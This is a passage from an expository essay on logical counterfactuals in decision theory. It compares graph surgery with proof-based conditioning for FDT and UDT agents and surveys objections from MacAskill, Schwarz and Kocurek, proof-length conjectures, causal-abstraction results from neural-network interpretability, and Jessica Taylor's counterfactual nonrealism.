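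The 80% figure alone does not justify the graph. Suppose that the opponent never runs or inspects the agent's program. Instead, one firm wrote both programs, half of the firm's programs cooperate, and programs that it sells as a pair make the same choice 80% of the time. The agent's algorithm now has no arrow to the opponent's action, so setting it leaves the opponent cooperating with probability 0.5:

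| Why the players match 80% of the time | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent runs the agent's program and sometimes reverses the answer | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| The same firm wrote both programs | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If half of all agents cooperate, the records of past games look the same in both cases. Both players cooperate in 40% of games, both defect in 40%, and each of the two mismatches makes up 10%. Yet surgery recommends cooperating in one case and defecting in the other.

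### The same outputs from different graphs

Deterministic programs present the same problem in a simpler form. Compare these two:

```
Program 1:    X := 1
              Y := X

Program 2:    X := 1
              Y := 1
```

Both programs end with X = 1 and Y = 1. If someone holds X at 0, the first program ends with Y = 0 and the second with Y = 1. By Icard's test for direct causes, only the first has an arrow from X to Y.

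We cannot distinguish these programs by their outputs. Every run returns the same two values, and statistics do not help because a constant is statistically independent of everything else. If X is an agent's action and Y its payoff, the programs differ in what payoff a different action would have produced, even though the actual action and payoff are the same in each. So the answer to a logical counterfactual has to come from something other than the programs' outputs.

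When chance is involved, even the arrows may not be enough. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *Would life be more interesting if I were in AI?*, give an example in ProbLog, a programming language whose logical rules can each hold with a stated probability. Half of all patients receive a treatment. Treated patients recover with probability 0.7 and untreated patients with probability 0.5. Two programs produce these figures:

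- In the first, every patient has a 0.5 chance of recovering anyway, and treatment adds a separate 0.4 chance of a cure. A treated patient recovers with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.
- In the second, one rule gives untreated patients a 0.5 chance of recovery, and another gives treated patients a 0.7 chance.

Both programs have a single arrow, from treatment to recovery, and in both, treating a patient gives a 0.7 chance of recovery. They differ on how likely it is that an untreated patient who recovered would also have recovered with treatment. In the first program, whatever cured him would have worked with treatment too, so the probability is 1. In the second, the rule behind his recovery applies only to untreated patients, so the probability is still 0.7.

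The opponent who usually copies the agent has the same ambiguity. It might make a single random draw that decides whether it copies the agent, or it might make separate draws for cooperation and for defection. The values are 1.6 and 1.4 in both cases, so an agent choosing now doesn't need to know which is true. The difference matters for questions about a finished game. If both players cooperated, the probability that the opponent would have defected had the agent defected is 1 with a single draw and 0.8 with separate draws.

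Rückschloß and Weitkämper also prove that, within a restricted class of programs, the probabilities and the arrows together determine the whole program, so a learner with enough data could recover it. Programs in this class have no loops and no rules with negative conditions, such as "if the patient is untreated".

The result does not rebut the objection, because the learner starts with the correct arrows. The result also depends on restricting the rules to a class that includes the first treatment program but not the second. If the second had generated the data, a learner restricted to this class would still select the first and return 1 instead of 0.7.

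### Can the code supply the arrows?

The natural reply is that A() and U() are programs, and a program is more than a list of inputs and outputs. Icard writes that "programs themselves have a causal structure". The two programs for X and Y have different texts, and a reader can tell from the second line of each which has the arrow. Likewise, a reader can see from the code of U() that it calls A(), so the modeller need not invent the graph.

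Icard proves that no algorithm can find the arrows of every program. A computer can search through all pairs of interventions that differ only in the value of X. If there is an arrow from X to Y, the search eventually finds a pair that gives Y different values, but if there is no arrow, it may run forever.

To show that no better method exists, Icard relates the problem to one already known to be unsolvable. Given any program T, we can build another that runs T on the value of X and writes the result to Y. There is an arrow from X to Y exactly when T does not give the same result for every input, but no algorithm can decide this for every T. For example, T might run another program Q for X steps and return 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. T then returns 0 for every input unless Q eventually stops, so deciding whether the arrow exists would decide whether Q ever stops, which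 no algorithm can do for every program.

This limit matters less for small decision problems. If each variable has finitely many possible values and the program always stops, a computer can try every setting. With 20 yes-or-no variables, testing one arrow from X requires checking at most 2¹⁸ (262,144) settings of the other 18 variables, each with both values of X. In the five-and-ten problem, one can set A()'s output to 5, then to 10, and run the rest of U() each time.

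A more serious difficulty is that the code's own graph may not be the one that FDT needs. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, U() might begin like this:

```
p := A()
q := A()
return the first player's payoff for p and q
```

There is no arrow between p and q. If A() returns C and someone holds p at D, the second line still sets q to C, and the payoff is 3. The graph read directly from the code is therefore like the causal graph, on which a twin defects. To get a logical node, the modeller has to replace both calls with a single variable. That is easy when both lines contain "A()", but if the second line calls a disguised copy, the modeller again has the difficulty of recognising it.

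The arrows in a program's text can also point the wrong way. In *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, Habib, Belle and He (2026) explain that languages such as ProbLog have no built-in operation for setting a variable. They add one by performing surgery on the program's rules, and prove that it gives the right answers if the program faithfully encodes a causal model and has exactly one solution for each outcome of the random facts.

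The first condition excludes many useful programs. A programmer who wants to predict storms could reasonably write "if the barometer reads low, the air pressure is low" and "if the air pressure is low, there will be a storm". These rules work well for someone who reads the barometer. But if someone sets the reading to "low" by hand, the program after surgery still implies low pressure and a storm. The deletion works as intended, but the first rule goes from the reading to the pressure, as a forecaster's reasoning does, even though the pressure causes the reading.

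### Cutting only where the model allows it

Another reply is that such mistakes are the modeller's fault, not a fault of surgery. On this view, nobody should set a node unless the modeller intended it as a place to intervene and the graph includes everything that responds to it. A missing arrow must represent a real independence. A graph of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma with no connection between the two actions fails this requirement, since the actions always match, so neither action should be set in that graph.

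Following this advice often means asking how a predictor works. Imagine a psychologist who usually predicts correctly whether someone will take one box or two. If the psychologist relies only on what the person wrote before last year, the person's present thoughts cannot affect the prediction, but they can if the psychologist watches the person's face at the moment of choice. A careful modeller would include an arrow from the person's present deliberation to the prediction only in the second case. A supporter of logical nodes might add one in the first case too, if the same decision procedure produced both the old writings and the present choice.

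The advice is sound, but following it requires the modeller to know what would respond to a change in a node before surgery can begin. The independence requirement also helps little with deterministic programs whose outputs are already known. In the two-line programs, X and Y pass every statistical test of independence, even though one of the programs has an arrow between them.

Causal modellers face this difficulty too, but they can do experiments. Someone who is unsure whether barometers cause storms can push the needle down and see whether a storm follows. Logical counterfactuals can't be tested this way, because nobody can make an unaltered A() return a different value and see what U() does.

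### What the proof-based method takes for granted

Proof-based conditioning also starts from assumptions. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm needs formal descriptions of the world's program and the agent's, so someone has to turn the situation into code and specify which program is the agent. But they don't have to specify where that program occurs in the world, how many copies there are, or what depends on what, because the proofs have to establish this.

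Soares and Fallenstein go further. They argue that if we could reason about the effects of A() = a on every other algorithm, which we must do to draw the graph, we would not need the graph at all. The world is itself an algorithm that contains the agent, so we could work out directly how it would behave if A() returned a.

Proof-based conditioning still depends on an accurate description of the world. Suppose that A() returns 10 in the five-and-ten problem, and that a programmer who knows this shortens U() to a single line, "return 10". The value of U() stays the same, but PA now proves A() = 5 → U() = 10, because U() returns 10 whatever A() does. A proof-based agent that tests the $5 first would take it, expecting 10, but would get $5 in the situation the code was meant to describe. Surgery on the shorter program would go wrong in the same way, because the program no longer represents the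 dependence of U() on A().

Both methods therefore need a description that is accurate about more than what actually happens. Surgery needs a graph of the dependencies, with every copy of the agent already attached to the right node. Proof-based conditioning needs only code, and it may find disguised copies of the agent without having them marked in advance. But even with the right code, it can follow h instead of g, and it fails on simple agents such as the program that always returns Low.

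### Which algorithm is a machine running?

So far the agent's program has been given as code, but real agents are physical objects. William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm.

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when ours would not. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm, which computes the answer and then reverses its sign. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm in different notations. Nothing physical distinguishes the two possibilities. MacAskill thinks the same is true of an agent and a predictor's simulation of it. FDT recommends taking one box on one interpretation and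 both boxes on another.

A reader replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that their states correspond one to one, and that this is enough. If the simulation answers in French, "une boîte" corresponds to "one box", and that correspondence is what matters to whoever fills the boxes. The simulation may also use more electricity than the agent or run faster, but neither difference affects the money.

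This is a good answer to the case of the calculators. Surgery requires only a graph that shows how one output depends on the other. An arrow with the rule "reverse the sign" does this as well as a shared node, so the two processes need not count as the same algorithm. MacAskill expects the problem to recur for any account of such dependence, however, and gives a harder example. Most accounts of physical computation allow any mapping from physical states to the states of an algorithm, so a single process may run very many algorithms at once. Suppose some part of the US economy happened to be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm. If the agent imagined its algorithm returning something else, it would also have to imagine a different economy, even though that difference is irrelevant to its choice.

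In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski replied to these objections and agreed that a successful account must not have this consequence. One could try to exclude the economy by requiring that it would still have followed the algorithm if the inputs had been different, but the account could not start from that requirement, because it is another counterfactual.

Demski's main defence is that other theories need the same kind of fact. Anyone who thinks a mind is a computation must suppose that some physical processes run particular computations and others do not. Demski also suggests treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, as many people treat probabilities, but admits that further indeterminacy is still a drawback. These replies do not solve the problem, since the other theories may also depend on facts that do not exist.

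Even a modeller who knows what each process computes may not know whether to draw an arrow. MacAskill points out that a predictor need not run anything like the agent's algorithm. It might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks FDT then loses much of its original motivation, which was to take one box. Several readers thought that taking both is clearly right here, because nobody's choice changes their nationality. Demski suggested a third possibility, in which perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and it influenced how they choose. If one of them had chosen differently, others who read it might have done so too, which would slightly change what the predictor should expect of Scots.

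MacAskill also imagines a series of cases that begins with a brain lesion affecting both the choice and the contents of the box, and ends with a full predictor. Each case differs only slightly from the one before, yet at some point FDT switches from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski answered that any theory that picks the best option will switch abruptly when a small change makes another option slightly better. That answer works if the dependence can strengthen gradually along the series, but not if the modeller must treat each process as either an implementation of the agent's algorithm or unrelated to it.

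MacAskill said that without an account of these dependencies, FDT is "a promissory note". Demski replied that causal decision theory has the same problem, because it also takes the structure of its graph as given. Demski added that a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than to learn that the two run on separate computers.

Demski had gone further and argued that causal decision theory must deal with logical counterfactuals in any case, because "physics is math". A reader objected that we can already use a physical model to answer questions about a different starting state, by changing the state and applying the model's laws from there. Demski then withdrew the argument. The comparison is therefore fair to some extent, but causal graphs are supported by experiments and physical models, and nobody has found an equivalent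 for logical graphs.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz raises a different objection, about what it means to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal.

In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept everything that follows from it. When they derive a contradiction, they conclude that the supposition is false. If an FDT agent supposed in this way that FDT recommends two boxes, when it does not, the agent could conclude anything, including that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

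Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs would remain coherent. While it makes the supposition, the agent should stay certain of basic arithmetic, since otherwise it could not calculate anything. But basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so an agent certain of both would violate the laws of probability.

Surgery avoids the first problem by deleting the rule that computes the agent's output, so no contradiction arises. It avoids the second only if the agent also sets aside the arithmetic that would let it recompute that output, while keeping the arithmetic it needs to calculate the payoff. The graph separates these two kinds of arithmetic. Surgery therefore answers Schwarz's questions, but it relies on the modeller to decide which mathematical truths the agent should keep.

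Suppose FDT gives different outputs in problems P and P′. Schwarz also asks whether an agent that imagines a different output in P may hold the output in P′ fixed. If not, the agent might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other. FDT's formula sets the output for one set of inputs, which suggests a separate node for each set. But if twins play the Prisoner's Dilemma on screens that show the "cooperate" and "defect" buttons in opposite places, their inputs differ. Without an arrow between their nodes, each twin would hold the other's choice fixed and defect.

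An example of Schwarz's also depends on whether two decisions share a node. An agent is deciding whether to have children. It knows that children would make its life miserable, but it would rather be miserable than never have existed. It has reason to believe that its father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If the two decisions share a node, supposing that FDT recommends against children makes it likely that the agent never existed, so FDT recommends having them. If the decisions have separate, unconnected nodes, FDT recommends against having children. One commenter objected that the father's problem must have been different, since his own existence did not depend on his choice in the same way. Schwarz replied that the agent has only some reason to believe that the two problems were the same. Surgery can be performed on either graph, and Schwarz and the commenter are arguing about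 which one to draw.

Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box. This is false of some agents, but it isn't contradictory. Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Kocurek prefers causal decision theory but accepts FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument.

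The phrase "my algorithm" can mean a particular algorithm or whichever algorithm I run, just as "the tallest student" can mean a particular person or whoever happens to be tallest. On the second reading, "if my algorithm had recommended one box" supposes nothing impossible, since the agent might have run a different algorithm. The supposition is impossible only if the agent is certain that it would run the same function even if the output were different. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. People rarely meet it because they don't know what function describes their decisions, although someone might learn this after years of therapy or a series of brain scans.

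Artificial agents that know their own source code are more likely to meet the condition. A() has its exact text through quining, and the question was what would happen if *that* program returned something else, so Kocurek's way of avoiding impossible suppositions does not help with A(). Even for people, it leaves the structure of the graph undecided, because it does not settle whether the predictor's model would have been different if the person had run a different algorithm. Kocurek assumes it would, treating the algorithm's output as a kind of common cause of the choice and the prediction.

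For agents that do meet the condition, Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable and mentions several existing accounts. One ranks impossible worlds by how similar they are to the actual world. Another adds nodes for mathematical facts to causal graphs. Kocurek favors a third, on which someone who supposes an impossible sentence reinterprets its words and asks what would be true on the new interpretation. This account also answers Schwarz's worry about coherence, because the agent can use "not" in an unusual sense while the theorist uses the ordinary sense to describe the agent's probabilities.

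Kocurek admits that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context determines which. Arguably, no single graph or ranking of worlds works for every problem, so researchers might develop one for each application, or let artificial agents learn which ones lead to the most utility. An agent that learned this way would see the results only of the actions it takes, a problem Garrabrant found for agents using logical inductors.

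### A hole for the agent

The way theorists set up decision problems can make it easy to overlook how much they supply. Demski and Garrabrant observe that correct counterfactual reasoning looks simple from the outside. We describe a problem, put an agent into it, and try another agent if the first does badly. To do this, we must already have divided the universe into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, which they say "is most of the work". An agent inside the world cannot start from that division, because it does not observe how the world would respond to a different agent.

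In the five-and-ten problem, the hole is visible in the code of U() wherever "A()" appears. The optimality theorem for modal UDT also depends on such a hole, because it compares A() with other programs that could take its place.

Demski's comments on MacAskill's post suggest how a theorist could get a suitable hole. Demski thinks nobody should state a decision problem without a definite procedure for putting agents into it. For Newcomb's problem, the procedure might be to install a program in the agent and give the predictor a copy. Installing a different program then changes both, so we can tell from the procedure which parts of the world vary together. A designer who actually installs the program has an objective basis for the graph. But this compares different programs, while the original question was about a single program with a different output.

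Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and theorists are fooling themselves. They reply that the puzzle would remain even if counterfactuals were the agent's own inventions. People do take the $10, so their decision-making must involve something that formal theories have not yet captured.

### How much of the charge stands

The charge is weakest in the five-and-ten problem. A modeller can read the rule g from the code of U() without looking inside A(), whereas PA can derive the rule h only by using A()'s code. A modeller who keeps the two programs apart therefore has a reason to choose g without already knowing the right action. The proof-based agent also had a proof of g, but it took the $5 because nothing in its method made it ignore h. Surgery excludes h by deleting A()'s rule.

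The modeller also needs a reason to treat two programs as one when one is a disguised copy of the other. Even people who know all the relevant facts may disagree about which arrows to draw when the graph includes an imperfect model of the agent or a predictor that relies on loose correlations.

The charge therefore shows that graph surgery derives some logical counterfactuals from others that the modeller has supplied, rather than defining them. It does not show that all graphs are equally good, or that proof-based conditioning is the better method. Fully answering the charge would require a procedure that produces the graph from the code of A() and U().

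## Attempts to derive the graph, or to do without it

A procedure that extracts the graph from code has to distinguish conditionals that describe a real dependence from those that hold only because A() never returns the output in question. PA proves both kinds, but their proofs often differ in length. In the five-and-ten problem, "if A() returns 10, U() returns 10" follows from one line of U(), while proving the spurious conditional about the $10 requires reasoning about A()'s whole search. Garrabrant suggested that a short proof might indicate a genuine counterfactual.

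### Short proofs

Garrabrant conjectured at a MIRI workshop on decision theory that a sentence ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of a sentence φ if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ.

A refutation of φ becomes a proof of φ → ¬ψ with one or two more steps, and proofs of φ → ψ and φ → ¬ψ together refute φ. The conjecture therefore amounts to trusting a conditional when its proof is much shorter than any refutation of its antecedent. Someone who follows it reasons from the impossible antecedent but stops long before reaching the contradiction.

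Most people at the workshop thought the conjecture could not be right, but they changed their minds after failing to find a good counterexample, and nicknamed it the "trolljecture". Garrabrant deliberately kept it informal. Nobody had a definition of "legitimate counterfactual consequence", which would have solved many open problems, so Garrabrant gave examples. If 3SAT, a standard hard search problem, could be solved quickly, then P would equal NP. This is a legitimate consequence whether or not P = NP is true. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of taking both boxes.

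Garrabrant provisionally took "much shorter" to mean half as long. One could instead say that some computable function sets the required gap, but then no single pair of sentences could refute the conjecture. Garrabrant also left the proof system open, because otherwise a critic could choose a system too weak to contain the short proof that explains why a consequence seems wrong.

Eisenstat refuted the conjecture for PA in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. PA proves that the risky action in that problem yields 0 and has no proof that it yields anything else, so the conjecture gives the wrong answer however one defines "much shorter". But a theory that also has "PA is consistent" as an axiom has a short proof that the action yields 10, which is the kind of case Garrabrant had wanted to set aside.

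One reader stood by the conjecture despite Eisenstat's objection to the "causally backwards" step from the agent's action to the proof that must have produced it. The reader replied that an agent needs such steps to work out what a closely related algorithm would do, because it has to reason from its own action and decision rule to a mathematical fact, and from that fact to the other algorithm's output. Banning backward inferences might therefore also remove the links between related programs that the proof-based method was supposed to find.

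### The revised conjecture

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by reasoning openly from inconsistent axioms. Let T be a set of axioms and d(φ) the length of the shortest proof of φ from T. The value of φ is then

d(¬φ) / (d(φ) + d(¬φ)).

If the shortest proof of φ has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of ¬φ has 9,900, the value of φ is 0.99. When T is consistent and proves φ, ¬φ has no proof, so the value is 1.

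For Eisenstat's example, T consists of PA, "PA is consistent" and "A() = 1". These axioms contradict one another, but the contradiction takes some work to find. A proof that U() = 10 needs only the code of U() and the two added axioms, while a proof that U() = 0 must use Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The sensible answer, U() = 10, therefore gets a value near 1.

Adding the axiom "PA is consistent" has the same effect as leaving out an arrow from the agent's output to PA's consistency, since both hold that fact fixed while we suppose a given output. To avoid choosing such axioms case by case, the post limits the conjecture to agents and worlds written in provability logic, where a standard series of increasingly strong axioms eventually determines what the agent and the world do.

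If T leads to a contradiction in n symbols, every sentence has a proof not much longer than n, so no value can be very close to 0 or 1. The post presents this as a possible advantage, because a mathematician can say quite a lot about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but very little about what it would be like if a simple sum had a different answer. But proof length does not explain how mathematicians reasoned fairly coherently in naive set theory before Bertrand Russell found a short contradiction in it. The post offers the values only for judging an agent from outside, not as a way for the agent to choose.

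According to an update at the top of the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version as well. He later said that it was not deep, because it is easy to write statements that are hard to evaluate. Slepnev's 2012 example had shown that a long calculation in U() can make the sensible proof longer than the spurious one. Proof length measures how hard a fact is to prove, and a fact can be hard to prove even when the dependence behind it is obvious.

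### Logical causality from fixed points

Slepnev's account of logical causality uses no proof lengths. It starts from the observation that 1 + 1 = 2 does not cause 2 + 2 = 4 in any ordinary sense, and asks what it could mean for one sentence of arithmetic to control another. Let A be a sentence that is true exactly when PA proves that A implies O:

A ↔ □(A → O).

A stands for an action and O for the outcome it is meant to bring about. O may itself mention A. Four simple cases show the pattern:

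| O is defined as | A turns out to be | O turns out to be |
|---|---|---|
| A true sentence | True | True |
| A false sentence | False | False |
| A | True | True |
| ¬A | False | True |

The last two rows are the two versions of Slepnev's chocolate problem, where A means "the agent says yes" and O means "the agent gets chocolate". O is true in every row except the one where it is false by definition.

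The same method works with several actions and outcomes. The agent lists every provable statement of the form "if these actions, then these outcomes" and picks the actions paired with the outcomes it likes best. Suppose there are two yes-or-no actions, and the agent wants the first to be true and the second false. It finds a proof that this combination gives the desired outcome. It could choose a different combination only if it found a proof that the different combination also gives the desired outcome. Choosing that combination would make the proved statement's antecedent true and its consequent false, which is impossible if PA proves only truths.

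This defines successful control, but not what an untaken action would have led to. Spurious conditionals about untaken actions can still be provable, and Slepnev needs only to show that they never lead to a worse outcome. One reader declined to call this logical causality, since that name suggests an answer to any mathematical "what if", including those unrelated to actions. The method also assumes that someone has specified which sentences are actions and which are outcomes, and that PA can prove what each action implies. When these assumptions hold, the method gives good choices, but it does not produce a graph.

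### Prices for impossible statements

*Counterfactual Induction* tries to build proof length into a logical inductor, which sets its probabilities through a market where simple programs, called traders, buy and sell bets on sentences. Once the market has learned that a sentence is almost certainly false, traders can cheaply distort the probabilities conditional on it. The post also suggests that people don't compute conditional probabilities by division. Someone who wonders how a shortage of Estonian lumber would affect the price of pencils imagines the shortage and thinks about pencils, without first estimating the probability of both together.

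The post therefore gives each sentence φ a value directly, within an imagined world described by a set of statements A. An obvious candidate for this value is

(length of the shortest contradiction from A and φ) / (length of the shortest contradiction from A).

If φ adds nothing that helps to refute A, the ratio is near 1. If A quickly refutes φ but takes a long time to refute itself, the ratio is near 0. But φ and ¬φ can both have ratios near 1, when neither shortens the contradiction. The post therefore uses a version of this ratio only as an upper limit, and adds four requirements:

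- Sentences that are equivalent by simple propositional logic, given A, have the same value.
- The values of φ and ¬φ add up to 1.
- A itself has a value of 1.
- The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

The first two are meant to stop traders from profiting endlessly from fluctuating prices. The last reflects the fact that one can refute "φ or ψ" by refuting each part in turn.

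The resulting values need not form a probability distribution. Suppose that exactly one of four events must happen, and that every set of one, two or three of them has value ½. There are four statements of the form "one of these three events happens", and each event appears in three of them, so any probability distribution gives the statements probabilities that add up to 3. Their values add up to only 2, and a trader could profit from the difference whatever distribution the market chose.

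The post shows that some values satisfy every requirement except the last, but it could not establish that the last is compatible with the others, and it invites counterexamples. Even if the requirements are all compatible, the construction depends on how one counts the length of a proof. It also has the same weakness that defeated the revised conjecture. If the sensible answer takes a long calculation to find, refuting the wrong answers takes a long time too, so the upper limits rule out very little.

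### Reading the graph off the computation

Proofs describe what follows from a program's code. One could instead study the running process and use causal abstraction to test which graph describes it correctly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to define when a physical system runs a given algorithm. MacAskill doubted that there is a fact of the matter about this.

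Let L be a detailed, low-level model of the system and H a simpler, high-level graph. One map, τ, translates states of L into states of H. Another, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The graph is faithful if, for every low-level intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

Intervening on the detailed system and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the simple graph. In the simplest kind of abstraction, each high-level variable corresponds to a separate group of low-level variables, and the graph ignores some of the differences within each group.

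This test is demanding, since the graph has to get every such counterfactual right, but more than one graph can pass it, even for the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The low-level program sets p := A() and q := A() and then looks up the payoff. A graph with separate nodes for p and q passes because it copies the program. A graph with a single node for the pair also passes, if τ translates only the states in which p and q agree. Setting the single node to "cooperate" then corresponds to setting both p and q to "cooperate", and the payoff is 2 in both the graph and the program. An agent that sets p in the first graph defects, while an agent that sets the shared node in the second cooperates. Each graph correctly describes a different intervention on the same program, and the test does not determine which intervention the agent should consider.

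Geiger and colleagues go further and allow a translation of the low-level model before the comparison, because a computation may store its variables in an unfamiliar form. They illustrate this with two circuits for the same task, which is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike in being matched or mismatched. Let same(x, y) be 1 if x equals y and 0 otherwise:

```
Circuit 1:    B1 := same(A1, A2)
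              B2 := same(A3, A4)
              C  := same(B1, B2)

Circuit 2:    D1 := same(A1, A2)
              D2 := same(same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4))
              C  := D2
```

The two circuits return the same answer for every input, and B1 always equals D1. When all four inputs are 0, B1, D1 and C are all 1. Setting B1 to 0 then changes C to 0, but setting D1 to 0 leaves C at 1 because Circuit 2 never uses D1.

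Yet one can translate Circuit 2 into Circuit 1 without losing information, by taking B1 to be D1 and B2 to be same(D1, D2). Setting B1 to 1 in Circuit 1 then corresponds to a more complicated change in Circuit 2, which sets D1 to 1 and makes D2 depend only on the last two inputs. On this definition, Circuit 2 runs Circuit 1's algorithm if the theorist allows such translations. Geiger and colleagues accept that implementation is relative to this choice.

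Other work confirms that the match between levels can fail to be unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) observes that exact agreement between the two levels under interventions does not determine where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one alignment can connect the same two models.

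### Every algorithm in every network

Researchers who study neural networks use causal abstraction to find out which algorithm a trained network runs. They usually allow only linear translations, such as rotating the space of a layer's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a faithful abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

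1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one.
2. Every layer of the network preserves all the information in the input.
3. Some state of each layer can produce every possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and has enough layers in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, which give a variable a value it would have had on some other input. It holds because a layer that preserves the whole input also preserves everything computable from it. A sufficiently complicated translation can therefore recover each variable of the chosen algorithm from the layer and, after an intervention, select a state that produces the required output.

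Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer could learn such translations. They measured how often an intervention on the network gave the output that the algorithm predicted. In a small network trained to compare two pairs, linear translations did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest where the network stores its variables. With non-linear translations the difference disappeared, and two of the three algorithms tested fitted every layer almost perfectly. The third algorithm stayed at about 50%, probably because the learned translation was not powerful enough. The most complex translations reached over 80% even in networks with random weights.

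They found the same with language models that had to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm records which name the sentence repeats and then returns the other name. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned this task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, and it fitted randomly initialized models of every size perfectly. None of these networks could do the task, so the translation must have been supplying the computation the researchers were looking for.

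This makes MacAskill's example of the US economy precise. If any translation is allowed, a physical process runs so many algorithms that "the algorithm it runs" does not determine a single graph. Limiting the translations requires an assumption about how the process stores information, which the interventions alone do not provide.

### Testing the graph on new cases

Geiger and colleagues reply that a translation that gives perfect control over a system is enough for a minimal notion of implementation. For a good explanation, they also require the algorithm to predict what the system does in new cases. A child who uses Circuit 1's method to compare pairs of shapes and faces should also succeed with arrows once they can tell up from down. If they fail, they probably never had the general method.

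Evidence from Sutter and colleagues supports this test. The learned translation failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will keep working.

Limiting the translations to linear ones still allows some false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an added neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect what the model does. A linear translation can still combine this neuron with a separate direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Interventions on the combined feature then make it look as though the model chooses plural verbs for female subjects.

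The paper proves that such features exist whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. The researchers also found them in practice. In Llama 3.1 8B, a learned feature appeared to be the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition, and interventions on it changed the tens digit as expected. But removing the two dimensions that contained it only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly relied on the feature even though it could control the answer. The interventions had worked on held-out examples, so success on new examples of the same kind does not rule out a false match.

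The test on new cases is hard to apply to the problems discussed here. A() takes no input and returns one output, so there are no further cases in which to check a proposed graph. A designer could study how A()'s source code behaves inside other world programs, but would first have to decide which changes to the world count as new cases of the same problem.

### No fact about what would have happened

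The researcher Jessica Taylor rejected the demand for logical counterfactuals in 2020. Taylor imagined a robot that learns its own source code, takes action X, and later runs the code and finds that it outputs X. The robot remembers thinking that it could have taken Y. A world in which that code outputs Y is incoherent, and reasoning about it will eventually reach a contradiction. Taylor proposed two ways to do without such worlds.

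Counterfactual nonrealism holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before it acts, the robot is uncertain about its choice, so it can use material conditionals such as "if I take Y, I get 10". Afterwards, it knows that it took X, and every material conditional beginning "if I take Y" is trivially true. Taylor says proof-based UDT works this way.

On this view, whether a decision is good depends on what the agent can prove. Someone with more time or computing power may already know what the agent will do, and so cannot use the same conditionals to judge whether the choice was good. The same problem arose when the proof-based algorithm evaluated a program that always returns Low. Taylor also acknowledged that spurious conditionals remain a danger. This view needs no graph, but it requires the agent to be ignorant of its own action in the right way.

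Demski objected to the use of material conditionals. Suppose an agent has an even chance of receiving some money and is deciding in advance whether to do a happy dance if it does. "If I get the money, I dance" is true whenever the agent gets no money. If the agent thinks it has a 1/2 chance of dancing if it gets the money, learning that the conditional is true lowers the agent's probability of getting the money from 1/2 to 1/3, so a harmless plan to celebrate looks like bad news. Taylor replied that an agent considering the dance should already have taken into account that it has the money.

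Demski also pointed to the problem in *Troll Bridge*, and Taylor agreed that it would trouble an agent that needs the chicken rule, as a nonrealist agent probably does. Demski thought a nonrealist should treat conditional beliefs as basic attitudes rather than compute them from the probabilities of conjunctions.

### If the action differed, so would the code

Taylor's preferred proposal is policy-dependent source code. The same code cannot produce two different policies, so if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, B, and would have read B when it inspected itself. On this view, the original question is mistaken because it changes the action but keeps an observation that depends on the action.

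This removes the spurious proof without a chicken rule. A proof that code A outputs X no longer makes it absurd to suppose Y, since an agent that took Y would not be running A. But supposing that the robot has code B also changes the past, because its programmers must have written B and something must have been different when they did. Taylor expects this chain of differences to end in different starting conditions, chance events or laws of physics.

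Demski thought that this only moves the difficulty further back and may lead to worlds unlike the real one. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and left has always yielded 10. To consider going right, it has to imagine a world whose programmers wrote an agent that goes right after that history. Such programmers might live in a world where right usually yields 100, and the real agent might then go right for a reason unrelated to its actual situation.

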